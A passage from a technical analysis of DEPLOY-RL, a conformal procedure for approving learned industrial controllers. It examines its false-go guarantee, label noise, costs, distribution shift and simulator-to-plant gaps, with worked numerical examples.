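The guarantee has four assumptions. The calibration policies and the new policy, together with their labels, must be exchangeable. The labels must come from scenarios that neither the search nor the certifier's training used. The certifier must be fixed before calibration and must not be trained on the calibration policies or the new one. ε must be below 0.5.

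The proof is short:

1. By the rank argument, the new policy's score s exceeds q with probability at most α.
2. If the verdict is go, then p̂ ≤ ε − q.
3. If the policy is also unsafe, its score is s = 1 − p̂, which is at least 1 − ε + q and therefore larger than q.
4. So every false go is a case in which s exceeds q, and the probability of a false go is at most α.

The third step needs only ε < 1, so the fourth assumption is stricter than necessary. With ε = 0.05, the score of a false go exceeds q by at least 0.95, though any excess would be enough.

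### The published results

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on their digital twin of a paper mill, which has 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 52 measured variables, 12 controls and 21 types of disturbance. Each Tennessee Eastman episode lasts 48 simulated hours. That simulator is public, but the mill's is proprietary, so outsiders can repeat only part of the work exactly.

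Averaged over both plants, 4.4% of deployed policies were false gos, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. The rate was 3.7% for the mill and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman, so the headline claim of a rate below 5% holds for the average but not for Tennessee Eastman. The procedure reached a definite verdict on 88.6% of policies, a share the article calls coverage.

Nine of the 14 baselines are controllers or training methods, such as PID and PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), rather than approval procedures. The article lists a coverage of 94.1% for PID but doesn't explain how a controller without an approval step can abstain. The other five are approval procedures and make a fairer comparison. The strongest three are a deep ensemble (which combines several networks), adaptive stress testing (which searches for likely failures) and the straddle rule.

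| Approval procedure | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85% coverage | Search episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Straddle rule | not given | not given | 7.2% | 185 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |

The main comparison omits the straddle rule, which is the closest competitor at equal coverage. DEPLOY-RL uses 18% fewer search episodes than the straddle rule, much less than the roughly twofold saving claimed in the abstract. The drop in false gos from 7.2% to 4.8% is still substantial.

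Removing the contract term from the search raised the false-go rate to 8.2%, removing active search raised it to 12.0%, and removing abstention raised it to 16.4%. The last result suggests that the certifier's low predictions were unreliable. If removing abstention means approving the 11.4% of policies on which the rule abstained, and the rule had originally approved 40% of all policies, then nearly 60% of the policies it abstained on must have been unsafe. The certifier had predicted a risk of at most 5% for every policy it abstained on.

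### When the margin does anything

The calculations from here on apply the published formulas to the published settings and are not in the article. They show that the margin q works only in a narrow range of cases.

If at most 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 have a score of zero, so q is zero. The rule then approves every policy with a predicted risk of at most 0.05, rejects the rest and never abstains. The guarantee still holds, but only because unsafe policies are rare.

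If 50 or more policies are unsafe, q equals 1 minus the 50th lowest predicted risk among them. Since the predicted risk p̂ can't be negative, the rule can approve a policy only if q is at most 0.05. This requires that no more than 49 of the unsafe policies have a predicted risk below 0.95.

| Unsafe policies among 500 | Number that must score 0.95 or higher before any approval |
|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | none (q = 0) |
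| 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 150 | 101 |
| 250 | 201 |

The case with 150 may be close to the experiment, because the PPO baseline had a false-go rate of 29.4%. A certifier trained on 200 policies would then need to have at least 95% confidence about two-thirds of the unsafe ones. This is possible if most unsafe policies fail in obvious ways, but it's demanding.

It also determines what p̂ can mean. If the certifier predicted each policy's failure rate perfectly, a policy that fails 12% of the time would have p̂ = 0.12 and a score of 0.88. With 150 such policies, q would be 0.88 and the rule would approve nothing. For the rule to work, p̂ has to be close to the probability that the policy is unsafe. But the rule compares this probability with ε, which limits the failure rate. An operator who tightened ε from 5% to 1% would also unintentionally require five times as much certainty from the certifier.

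Jang and colleagues report neither q nor the number of unsafe calibration policies, but their results give some indirect evidence about both. The rule approved some policies and abstained on 11.4%. Within a single calibration run, this can happen only if q is above 0 and at most 0.05, which requires at least 50 unsafe calibration policies. The published figures are averages over several runs, so q could have been outside this range in some runs.

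Approving every policy with p̂ below 1 − q would remove the problem. The proof still works, because an unsafe policy with such a p̂ has a score above q. For 50 or more unsafe policies, this is the threshold rule from the previous section. In that section's example, the 50th lowest predicted risk among 150 unsafe policies was 0.15. Both rules have the same 10% guarantee, but the threshold rule approved 73% of policies, whereas DEPLOY-RL's margin would be 0.85 and it would approve none.

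The difference arises because DEPLOY-RL uses split conformal prediction, a special case of the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. Split conformal prediction limits how often the certifier underestimates a risk by more than q. A false go is much rarer here than such an underestimate, so it makes more sense to use the false go as the loss. An operator who finds the threshold rule too lenient can choose a lower α, which has a known effect on the guarantee.

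### Which false gos the guarantee limits

The proposition limits only the joint false-go rate, which Bai and Jin call the "marginal deployment risk". They call the average risk per deployed case the "selective deployment risk". They recommend using the marginal risk when there is a fixed risk budget and the selective risk when only low-risk cases should go ahead. A plant about to let a policy control its valves seems closer to the second situation.

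Jang and colleagues call their method selective conformal risk control, but their proof doesn't bound the selective risk. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that selection disrupts the exchangeability between calibration and test cases. Its method starts from a selection rule that treats all n + 1 cases alike, which keeps the selected cases exchangeable. DEPLOY-RL calculates q from the calibration policies alone before applying it to the new one, so its approved policies aren't guaranteed to be exchangeable. If it approves half of all submissions, the theorem allows 20% of approvals to be false gos.

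In the experiment, 4.4% of approvals were false. The 88.6% coverage includes rejections, so at most 88.6% of policies were approved. The joint rate, meaning the share of all policies that were wrongly approved, was therefore at most 3.9%, well below the permitted 10%. This low rate reflects the certifier and policies used in the experiment. With different policies, it could rise to 10% without violating the theorem.

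The proposition doesn't guarantee the contract as formally defined either. The contract limits deployed failures in a single scenario, and a joint bound of 10% allows up to 14.5% of submissions to be approved and then fail their first episode. An operator who wants to bring that worst case down to 10%, and so satisfy the contract as written, could run the conformal step with α + 0.05(1 − α) ≤ 0.10, which gives α ≤ 5.3%.

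### Noise in the labels

A label based on 500 scenarios is least reliable for a policy close to the 5% limit.

| True failure rate | Correct label | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | safe | 11% |
| 4.5% | safe | 25% |
| 5.5% | unsafe | 36% |
| 6% | unsafe | 20% |
| 7% | unsafe | 4% |
| 8% | unsafe | under 1% |

Jang and colleagues say that this noise is small relative to α when M ≥ 500, but that depends on how many policies are near the limit. If 20% of submissions have a failure rate of 6%, then 4% of all submissions are unsafe policies labeled "safe". The rule could approve all of them in addition to the 10% that the theorem allows. If nearly all unsafe policies fail at least 8% of the time, the extra risk is negligible.

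Work on noisy labels offers some reassurance. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets contained the majority's label 93% of the time, above the 90% target. Noise usually spreads the scores out and makes the threshold more cautious. But coverage fell in another experiment, where the noise turned the rarest class into the most common one. They also prove that for any noise there is some score for which coverage gets worse. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) likewise notes that without further assumptions the guarantee holds only for the noisy labels.

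For policies, the labels can overstate or understate the number of false gos, depending on whether more of the approved policies have failure rates just below the limit or just above it. Suppose the rule approves 100 policies with a failure rate of 4% and 30 with a rate of 6%. The labels would show about 35 false gos (11 safe policies mislabeled as unsafe and 24 unsafe policies labeled correctly), when the true number is 30. With 30 policies at 4% and 100 at 6%, they would show about 83, when the true number is 100. Developers who tune policies until they barely pass an internal test could easily produce the second mix.

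An operator can calculate this noise because the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Running 2,000 scenarios per policy instead of 500 cuts the chance of wrongly labelling a policy with a 6% failure rate from 20% to about 3%, but labelling 500 calibration policies then takes a million episodes. The stricter labelling rule from the previous section takes no extra episodes but withholds approval from more of the safe policies.

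### The cost compared with a direct test

The reported 152 episodes cover only the search for one policy. Labelling 500 calibration policies with 500 scenarios each takes another 250,000 episodes. Each of these policies also needs its own search, as does each of the 200 policies used to train the certifier. If the training policies get labels of the same quality, the total is 700 × 652, or about 456,000 episodes, before the first real decision. The team also has to train all 700 policies. This may be feasible in a fast simulator. Jang and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a single graphics card for all their reported experiments.

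Even without this fixed overhead, DEPLOY-RL compares unfavourably with a direct test. A direct test with a 5% failure limit and 90% confidence allows three failures in 132 episodes, according to the sample sizes listed by GS and colleagues. DEPLOY-RL's search uses 20 more episodes. The direct test approves an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time, so if 30% of submissions are unsafe, its joint false-go rate is at most 3%, compared with the 10% that DEPLOY-RL guarantees.

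The 132-episode test rejects many safe policies. It approves 96% of policies with a true failure rate of 1%, but 73% at a rate of 2% and only 44% at 3%. A good certifier could do better, because its search shows how close a policy came to failing and in which conditions, while the direct test only counts failures. The published results don't include the share of safe policies that DEPLOY-RL approved, so it is hard to tell whether it does better.

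DEPLOY-RL uses 348 fewer episodes per decision than a 500-episode direct test. It has to judge about 1,300 policies before it has saved as many episodes as its calibration and training sets required. Stricter failure limits don't change this number much, because the direct test and the labels both need more episodes. If labelling a policy takes as many episodes as testing it directly, DEPLOY-RL always has to judge more policies than were labelled to break even.

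DEPLOY-RL is therefore worthwhile only for organisations that screen thousands of policies from one training process, or that already have a labelled archive and can run only a few new episodes per candidate. The search can be useful without the certifier because it shows developers where the policy fails.

The operator can also continue an inconclusive direct test instead of abstaining. Jiang and Yang (2026) propose this for simulated aircraft-like vehicles in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. A landing counts as safe only if it meets every limit on position, speed, pitch angle and ground contact. After each batch of landings, they update the probability that the controller's true success rate meets the requirement. They approve the controller if this probability is above an upper threshold, reject it if the probability is below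 a lower one, and keep testing if it is in between.

They contrast 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200, which have the same observed success rate. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true failure rate is at most 5% would be 43% after the first record and over 99.9% after the second. Someone responsible for one particular controller would most like to know this probability, but it depends on the prior. Approving a controller once the probability is high enough also doesn't limit the false-go rate among unsafe policies when the operator checks repeatedly. With the same prior and an approval threshold of 95%, a controller that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance of approval at the first opportunity, after 58 safe landings in a row, and more chances later. The sequential tests described earlier limit the false-go rate even with repeated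 checks.

Other evidence, such as simulation, can also supplement a candidate's own trials without a calibration set of other policies. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials of a robot policy with many simulated ones, which helps when real trials are the main expense.

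## Checking whether the calibration cases resemble the next case

A threshold that works on 500 calibration policies may not work on a policy from a different source. The guarantees for calibrated rules assume that the cases are exchangeable, and what this requires depends on what counts as a case.

In a direct test, the cases are episodes, and a tester can make them exchangeable by having the simulator draw every scenario from the contract distribution. In a calibrated approval rule, the cases are whole policies, and nobody draws the next submission at random, so exchangeability isn't guaranteed by design. Running more episodes per policy makes the labels more accurate, but it doesn't add policies or make them more like the next one.

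Suppose someone mixed the new policy's records, including its label, with those of the 500 calibration policies and removed all names and dates. If the policies are exchangeable, an expert would have a 1 in 501 chance of picking out the new one. Jang and colleagues write that selecting which policies to submit, or a training process that changes over time, would break this assumption.

### Selected policies

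DEPLOY-RL's calibration policies come from 18 training configurations, which differ in learning rate, network size and how strongly they encourage exploration. Each configuration has 28 seeds, for a total of 504 policies. Jang and colleagues call this grid "a practical approximation" to an exchangeable pool. However, engineers usually submit the best of many policies, not a random member of a grid.

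With 504 policies and α = 0.10, the threshold rule allows 49 false gos. Suppose all 49 come from two of the 18 configurations, which have 56 policies between them. The average over the grid is within the limit, but a new policy from one of those two has about an 88% chance of being a false go. The lack of false gos in the other sixteen doesn't reduce the risk for an engineer who prefers one of these two because it makes the most paper per hour.

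The way an engineer selects a policy can also raise or lower the false-go rate within a single configuration. Suppose an engineer trains ten policies, each with a 9.8% chance of being both unsafe and approved, and submits the most productive one that the rule would approve. If unsafe policies are always more productive than safe ones, the submission is a false go whenever the rule would approve at least one unsafe policy, which happens 64% of the time. If the engineer instead chose the policy with the lowest certifier score, the false-go rate would fall to about 4%, given the calibration figures from the earlier example (150 unsafe policies among 500).

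The remedy is to put the calibration policies through the same selection as the submitted ones. In the grid, each seed could stand for one complete tuning run over the 18 configurations, from which the engineer would pick a winner by the usual criterion. This would give 28 winners to calibrate on. At α = 0.10 the rule could allow at most one false go among the 28, since (1 + 1)/29 is 6.9% and (2 + 1)/29 is 10.3%. The calibration set would be much smaller, but it would consist of the kind of policy that people submit.

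Data can reveal some selection in which policies teams submit. If submissions are exchangeable with the calibration policies, each has about a one-in-four chance of ranking in the top quarter for productivity, and the chance that five independent submissions all do so is about 0.1%. A single top-quarter ranking is much weaker evidence of selection, and the rankings won't reveal selection based on something nobody recorded.

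### Clusters of similar policies

Policies with the same training configuration tend to succeed or fail together, so 28 seeds contain less information than 28 unrelated policies. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for this. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Jang and colleagues don't report the correlation in their grid. If it were 0.3, 500 policies in groups of 28 would be worth 500/(1 + 27 × 0.3), or about 55. The standard deviation of an observed false-go rate near 10% would then be 4 percentage points instead of 1.3.

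This matters most when the next policy has a configuration that isn't in the grid. If submissions came at random from the same 18 configurations, the calibration set would represent each fairly, and the clustering would do little harm.

For new configurations, an operator can treat each configuration as one case, whose loss is the share of its 28 policies that are false gos. This loss still never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, so conformal risk control applies with n = 18:

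(sum of the 18 shares + 1) / 19 ≤ α.

At α = 0.10, the shares of false gos can add up to at most 0.9, or 25 false gos among 504 policies instead of 49. At α = 0.05, the rule can't approve anything, because 1/19 (5.3%) is already above the limit. The guarantee also requires configurations drawn at random from the same range as future ones, which a fixed grid only approximates. A team able to do 504 training runs would do better to use 504 random configurations with one seed each.

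Clustering is fairly easy to detect. If the false-go rate is 10%, the rates of the 18 configurations should have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points without clustering and about 17 with a correlation of 0.3.

### Dependence over time

Episodes on a real machine can also cluster, as in the earlier example of a plant whose results depend on the day. Suppose failures at the mill come in runs of six, which is two days of production. A test of about 500 episodes then contains only 83 independent blocks, each failing or succeeding as a whole. The direct test allows 16 failures, so a policy passes if at most two blocks fail. A policy that fails 5% of the time passes about 21% of the time, compared with 3.4% if the episodes were independent.

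*Block methods* divide the record into stretches long enough that one stretch's outcome hardly helps to predict the next, and treat each stretch as one case. For the direct test, a cautious version counts a block as failed if any episode in it fails. With 83 blocks, ε = 5% and δ = 0.05, a policy then passes only if no block fails. If one failed block were allowed, a policy with a true block failure rate of exactly 5% would have a 7.6% chance of passing, above the 5% that δ permits.

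The tester can choose the block length by measuring how long another failure remains unusually likely after the first. This works for dependence that lasts days, but not for a seasonal pattern when the record covers only one summer.

### Changed conditions and weighted calibration

Sometimes the operator knows how the next cases will differ. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to this situation by giving each calibration case a weight: the probability of such a case in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. If w is the weight of the next case, the rule uses the least cautious setting λ for which

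(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary formula. The expected loss on the next case is still at most α if the weights are correct and the change is a *covariate shift*. In a covariate shift, the mix of observable features changes, but cases with the same features are as likely to be unsafe as before.

For example, suppose 400 of the 500 calibration policies come from training method A and 100 from method B, while future submissions will be half A and half B. Each A policy gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each B policy gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The next policy comes from B, and the certifier gives these results:

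| Threshold | False gos from A | False gos from B | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 14 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 14 | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| 0.15 | 29 | 20 | 10.0% | 14.1% |

At a threshold of 0.15, the weighted total is (29 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 2.5)/502.5, or 14.1%. The operator has to lower the threshold to 0.10 to stay within α = 0.10. If the calibration set had contained no B policies, no choice of weights could have helped.

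When the contract's scenarios change, the operator needs to recalculate the labels, because weighting the policies doesn't correct them. In the contract example, the policy that fails 4.3% of the time under the 70/30 mix becomes unsafe under an even mix, so its label changes although its features don't. If the operator has stored the results for normal and stressful episodes separately, recalculating the labels takes no new episodes unless the stressful conditions themselves have changed.

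For a direct test, the operator can also reweight episodes by *rejection sampling*, which keeps each case with a probability proportional to its weight. To turn 350 normal and 150 stressful episodes into an even mix, the operator keeps all the stressful ones and picks 150 normal ones at random, without looking at their outcomes. The ordinary binomial test then applies to these 300 episodes and allows 8 failures. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every case and multiplies its loss by its weight. The weighted losses are no longer 0 or 1, so the paper replaces the binomial test with a running score similar to the one in sequential tests.

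#### When the weights are estimates

In practice, somebody has to estimate the weights. Almeida and colleagues tested estimated weights on fraud detection, using bank data they divided into three groups by credit risk. They used two groups to set an alarm threshold for the third, aiming to keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. Without weights, the method could only hold false alarms in the high-risk group to about twice that limit. Estimated weights kept false alarms within the limit except in the medium-risk group, where the rate was about 0.25 percentage points too high. The researchers attribute this excess to errors in the weights.

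They had built these groups to differ only by covariate shift. In a second experiment, they calibrated an image classifier on six styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and used it on one style at a time. The weighted methods met the target for only two of the six styles, because the relation between features and labels had changed too. Weighting still brought the error closer to the target for the other four.

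Angelopoulos and colleagues left weighted control with estimated weights to future work. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, at any fixed threshold, errors in the weights change the estimated risk by at most the loss bound B times the average weight error. Suppose the operator in the example estimates the share of B policies from 20 recent submissions and gets 40% instead of the true 50%. The average weight error is 0.2, so the estimated risk could be off by up to 20 percentage points. At the threshold of 0.15, it is off by only 1.3 points, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. A finite-sample guarantee for a threshold chosen with estimated weights remains an open problem.

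Large weights cause a separate problem. In Aldirawi and colleagues' method for losses that can rise and fall, the main correction grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 2.5 makes the correction 2.5 times as large. Training more policies of an under-represented kind is more efficient than giving a few of them very large weights.

### Bounds for an unknown change

Even if the operator doesn't know what has changed, the guarantee can weaken gradually instead of disappearing. The *total variation distance* (TV) measures the size of the change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

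In the latest version of their article, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss of unweighted calibration by

α + B × (TV₁ + … + TVₙ),

where TVᵢ is the distance between calibration case i and the next case. This is a sum, not an average. With 500 cases and B = 1, a distance of only 0.002 per case adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless. The sum arises because the proof replaces every calibration case with a draw from the next case's distribution and adds up the distances.

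A different proof gives a bound that averages over the calibration cases. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Rina Foygel Barber and three co-authors, uses the distance between the distributions of the data before and after one calibration case is swapped with the next case. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), by Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, extends the result from prediction errors to general losses. For losses between 0 and 1, the unweighted bound on the expected loss is α plus 1/(n + 1) times the sum of these swap distances. If the cases are independent, each swap distance is at most 2TVᵢ.

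There is an even simpler bound if the calibration cases are independent draws from one source and the next case is an independent draw from another. The threshold depends only on the calibration cases, so changing the source of the next case adds at most one TV to the expected loss. For 500 cases and α = 10%, the three bounds are:

| TV for every case | Sum | Average of swaps | Change in next case only |
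|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 20% | 10.04% | 10.02% |
| 0.002 | over 100% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| 0.05 | over 100% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.30 | over 100% | 70% | 40% |

Even the tightest of these bounds allows a false-go rate of 40% when the distance is 0.30. The distance must cover labels as well as features, and a modest change in the scenarios can flip the labels of many policies close to the limit.

Operators can estimate part of the total variation distance (TV) by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The estimate usually covers only the inputs, because the new cases don't have labels yet. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so if a classifier reaches 65% accuracy on cases it hasn't trained on, the distance is probably at least about 0.30. An accuracy of 50% is less informative, because a better classifier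 might have found a difference.

#### Giving recent cases more weight

If the training process changes slowly, older policies will usually be less relevant than recent ones. Farinhas and colleagues use the weighted formula with a weight of 1 for the next case and smaller weights, fixed in advance, for the calibration cases. In one experiment, each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99. With 500 calibration policies, their weights would add up to about 98.

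If the policies are independent and their distance from the next policy grows by 0.0001 with each step back, the average-of-swaps bound exceeds α by 5 percentage points without weights and by 1.9 points with them. But weighting raises the allowance for the unseen case (the "+ 1") from 0.2% to 1% of the total. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that fixed weights don't weaken the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable. The true rate of drift is usually unknown, so an operator who chooses 0.99 is guessing how quickly old evidence goes out of date.

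### DEPLOY-RL under changed conditions

Jang and colleagues measured how several of these changes affected their procedure.

| Change | False-go rate among approvals | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | – |
| 10% mismatch with the contract | 7.2% | not given |
| 30% mismatch with the contract | 19.4% | 9.2% with rolling recalibration |
| Transfer to the other process | 12–15% | not given |
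| Correlation over time | 8.2% | 6.1% with block calibration |

When the mismatch triples from 10% to 30%, the increase in the false-go rate grows more than fivefold, from 2.8 to 15 percentage points. One would expect this if many approved policies are just below the failure limit, though the article doesn't report their failure rates. It also doesn't define the mismatch percentage, so an operator can't tell whether a particular plant is closer to 10% or 30%.

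These rates alone don't show that the 10% guarantee failed, because it applies to the joint rate. At 30% mismatch, the joint rate exceeds 10% only if the procedure approved more than about 52% of policies. But an operator who relied on the 4.4% measured under the original conditions would be wrong by a factor of more than four.

Neither remedy brings the rate back to 4.4%. Rolling recalibration, which updates the margin with newer cases, removes about two-thirds of the increase from the 30% mismatch, but it needs labels that reflect the new conditions, and these can cost as much as the original ones. Block calibration removes a little over half of the increase from correlation, but Jang and colleagues don't give the length of the blocks. They also say a new domain requires retraining the certifier, which seems right given the 12–15%.

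### When calibration changes the controller

An approval rule judges policies without altering them, but when the calibrated setting is part of the controller, calibration changes the controller's behaviour and therefore the data it will produce. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for controllers that use a *control barrier function*, a condition that each action must meet to keep the system in a safe region. The controller checks the condition with an approximate model of the process and adds a safety margin for the model's errors.

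A margin set by conformal prediction may be too small once the controller uses it. An engineer records the model's largest error in each of several runs and picks a margin that the largest error in a new run should exceed at most 10% of the time. But the margin changes the controller's actions, which take the system into different states, where the model's errors may be larger.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which a margin calibrated on one controller's runs makes a new controller unsafe. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that a positive action raises x, but a positive action actually lowers it. During calibration, the controller always applies an action of −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's errors in these runs lead to a margin of about 1.34. To keep x well above 0, the new controller chooses actions of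 1.34 − 0.5x. These are positive, so they lower x, and every run becomes unsafe. A larger margin would make the controller push x down harder.

Few engineers would use a model that gets the direction wrong, but smaller versions of the problem can occur with reasonable models. The proposed remedy is to collect new runs after each update and add a "distribution shift budget" for the next one. Let r be the present margin and q the bound from the new runs. The next margin, r′, must satisfy

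r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the model's error can grow when the margin changes. If r = 2.75, q = 2.0 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is 2.17, of which 0.17 covers the effect of the update itself.

They tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a maze with 17 obstacles. The model's error was supposed to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% when they calibrated only once, 87.2% when they recalibrated without a budget, and 99.8% with the full method. All three versions avoided unsafe states in every run, so in this experiment the faulty calibration broke the guarantee without causing harm. A budget calculated from general limits on the system's sensitivity can become very large for long runs, because it grows exponentially with their length.

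*Conformal Policy Control* instead reweights the old data to match the new policy. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also uses reweighting where the size of the shift is known, and separates ordinary covariate shift from *feedback* covariate shift, in which policy updates depend on the earlier data. When both controllers choose actions at random with known probabilities, an engineer can calculate the weights exactly, but they can still become very large over a long episode. If the new controller is 2% more likely than the old one to take each of the 480 actions in a paper-mill episode, the weight of that episode is more than 13,000.

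Ordinary approval rules can create a similar loop. Once developers know that a certifier score below 0.15 means approval, they may adjust their policies until the score is low enough. Some adjustments will make the policies safer, but others will only exploit the certifier's mistakes. The old calibration set contains no policies tuned this way. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies this kind of problem, where using a calibrated model changes the data it will face, and presents methods that recalibrate repeatedly. An operator can also keep the certifier and its scores secret, though this makes it harder for honest developers to learn why a policy failed.

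### What data can reveal

Clustering and short-term dependence show up in the calibration data because they are relations among cases the operator already has. Gradual drift can show up too, but tests for it often miss moderate changes. Suppose the share of unsafe policies rises from 30% in the first half of a 500-policy calibration set to 40% in the second. The operator can shuffle the order many times and count how often the two halves differ by at least that much. At the 5% significance level, this test would miss the change about 35% of the time. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that the cases are exchangeable.

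Differences between the calibration set and the next policy are harder to detect. The operator can compare the new policy's features with those of earlier policies, but can't tell from the features whether it is as safe as earlier policies with the same certifier score. That depends on how the developers trained and selected it, so the operator needs their full training record and someone who can judge whether a change to the reward function or software matters.

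The operator could test the new policy directly by labelling it with a full set of fresh episodes, but that would make the calibrated rule unnecessary. Labelling only a random sample of the policies approved in a given period takes fewer episodes. If none of 30 sampled policies is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the false-go rate among that period's approvals is 9.5%, apart from errors in the labels. At 500 episodes per policy, this takes 15,000 episodes. Because the check doesn't rely on the calibration set, it can detect the effects of selection, drift and tuning to the certifier, even if nobody suspected them. It can't establish that the first policy from a new training method is safe, so that policy should get its own direct test.

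## Carrying a simulator's verdict over to the real system

If the test episodes come from a simulator, the guarantees so far apply only to failures in the simulator. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of simulated episodes and 6% of real ones. With ε = 5%, it is unsafe on the real machine, but the 500-episode test approves it 97% of the time. A 5,000-episode test would approve it almost every time, because a larger sample measures the 2% simulated failure rate more precisely. Jang and colleagues call their guarantee "simulator-relative" and describe DEPLOY-RL as a gate, "not a standalone sim-to-real solution".

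### Why more simulated runs don't help

The total variation distance from the previous section links the two failure rates:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + distance between simulated and real episodes.

This follows directly from the definition, because failure is one of the events that the distance covers. With a failure rate of 2% in simulation and a distance of 0.04, the real rate can be as high as 6%. Extra runs shrink only the uncertainty about the first term:

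| Simulated episodes | Failures | 95% upper bound on the simulated rate | Upper bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.0% | 6.0% |

An operator who knows the distance can compensate with a stricter test. To keep the real rate below 5% at a distance of 0.04, the simulated rate must be below 1%, and the 500-episode test then allows one failure instead of 16.

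The distance is usually unknown, and there are two reasons to expect it to be large. The first is that small errors add up over an episode. The simplest way to guarantee a distance of at most 0.04 over the paper mill's 480 one-minute steps is to make every simulated minute match a real one to within about 0.00008. The second is that the distance depends on the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit small errors in a simulator. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. A simulator that matches the plant well under a PID controller may therefore match it badly under a policy trained in that simulator.

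The strictest standard of fidelity that Dann and colleagues consider is the largest distance between the simulator and reality over all policies of interest. They think this standard is infeasible for large systems and often unnecessary. For example, a simulator that leaves out television static in the background of a robot's camera image is far from reality by this measure, but the robot may fail exactly as often in simulation as in reality. The bound above can then be much too pessimistic. They instead train the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy whose simulated and real rewards differ most. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this cut the prediction error in the regions that matter most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This improves the simulator, but an operator still needs a measured limit on the remaining error.

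### The checks on the paper-mill model

Jang and colleagues compared their paper-mill model with held-out production records, checking the distribution of each signal, its correlation over time, and the response to step changes. A simulator that failed these checks would be hard to defend, but passing them does not limit the distance between the simulator and the real mill.

Suppose a sensor drifts in 10% of real lots and a valve responds late in 10%, and both problems have the same cause, so they always occur together. The simulator reproduces each problem's frequency but generates the two independently, so they coincide in only 1% of simulated lots. A policy that fails only when both occur has a failure rate of 1% in simulation and 10% on the mill. In the simulator, each signal on its own has the right distribution and correlation over time, and a step test under normal conditions gives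 the right response. The distance between simulated and real lots is 0.18.

Another weakness of production records is that they show only how the plant responded to whatever controlled it at the time. Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. A model learned from logged data is reliable only for actions that appear in the logs, and a new policy may choose others. For instance, records of manual operation at the plant in Yokkaichi would have contained little information about how the column responds to the valve movements that surprised its operators.

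More records help, but they can't prove that the distance is small. A kind of disturbance that affects 4% of lots has about a 9% chance of being absent from a sample of 60 lots. As with the classifier that tells old cases from new ones, a sample can give a lower bound on the distance, but an upper bound requires extra assumptions.

### Robust conformal prediction

If the operator assumes a limit on the distance, conformal methods can build it into the threshold. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed this approach, known as robust conformal prediction, in *Robust Validation*. They measure the distance with an *f-divergence*, which is the average of f(t) over simulated episodes, where t is the ratio of an episode's real probability to its simulated probability and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different measures, including total variation and the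 chi-squared divergence.

The worst case within a given distance turns out to be an ordinary quantile at a stricter level. For total variation, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the formula

g(β) = max(0, β − r).

If the distance is at most r, a threshold that covers a share β of simulated scores covers at least β − r of real ones. To cover 90% of real scores at r = 0.04, the operator calibrates at the 94% level. With 500 calibration cases, the threshold is then the 471st smallest score instead of the 451st.

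The same adjustment works for approving policies, but r must be the distance between policies with simulated labels and policies with real labels. If that distance is 0.04 and α is 0.10, the threshold rule allows 29 false gos among 500 calibration policies instead of 49. The distance between labelled policies can be much larger than the distance between episodes. An error of 4 percentage points in the failure rate could change the label of every policy with a simulated rate between 1% and 5% from safe to unsafe. If half of the policies are in that range, r could be 0.5, and no rule with α = 0.10 could approve anything.

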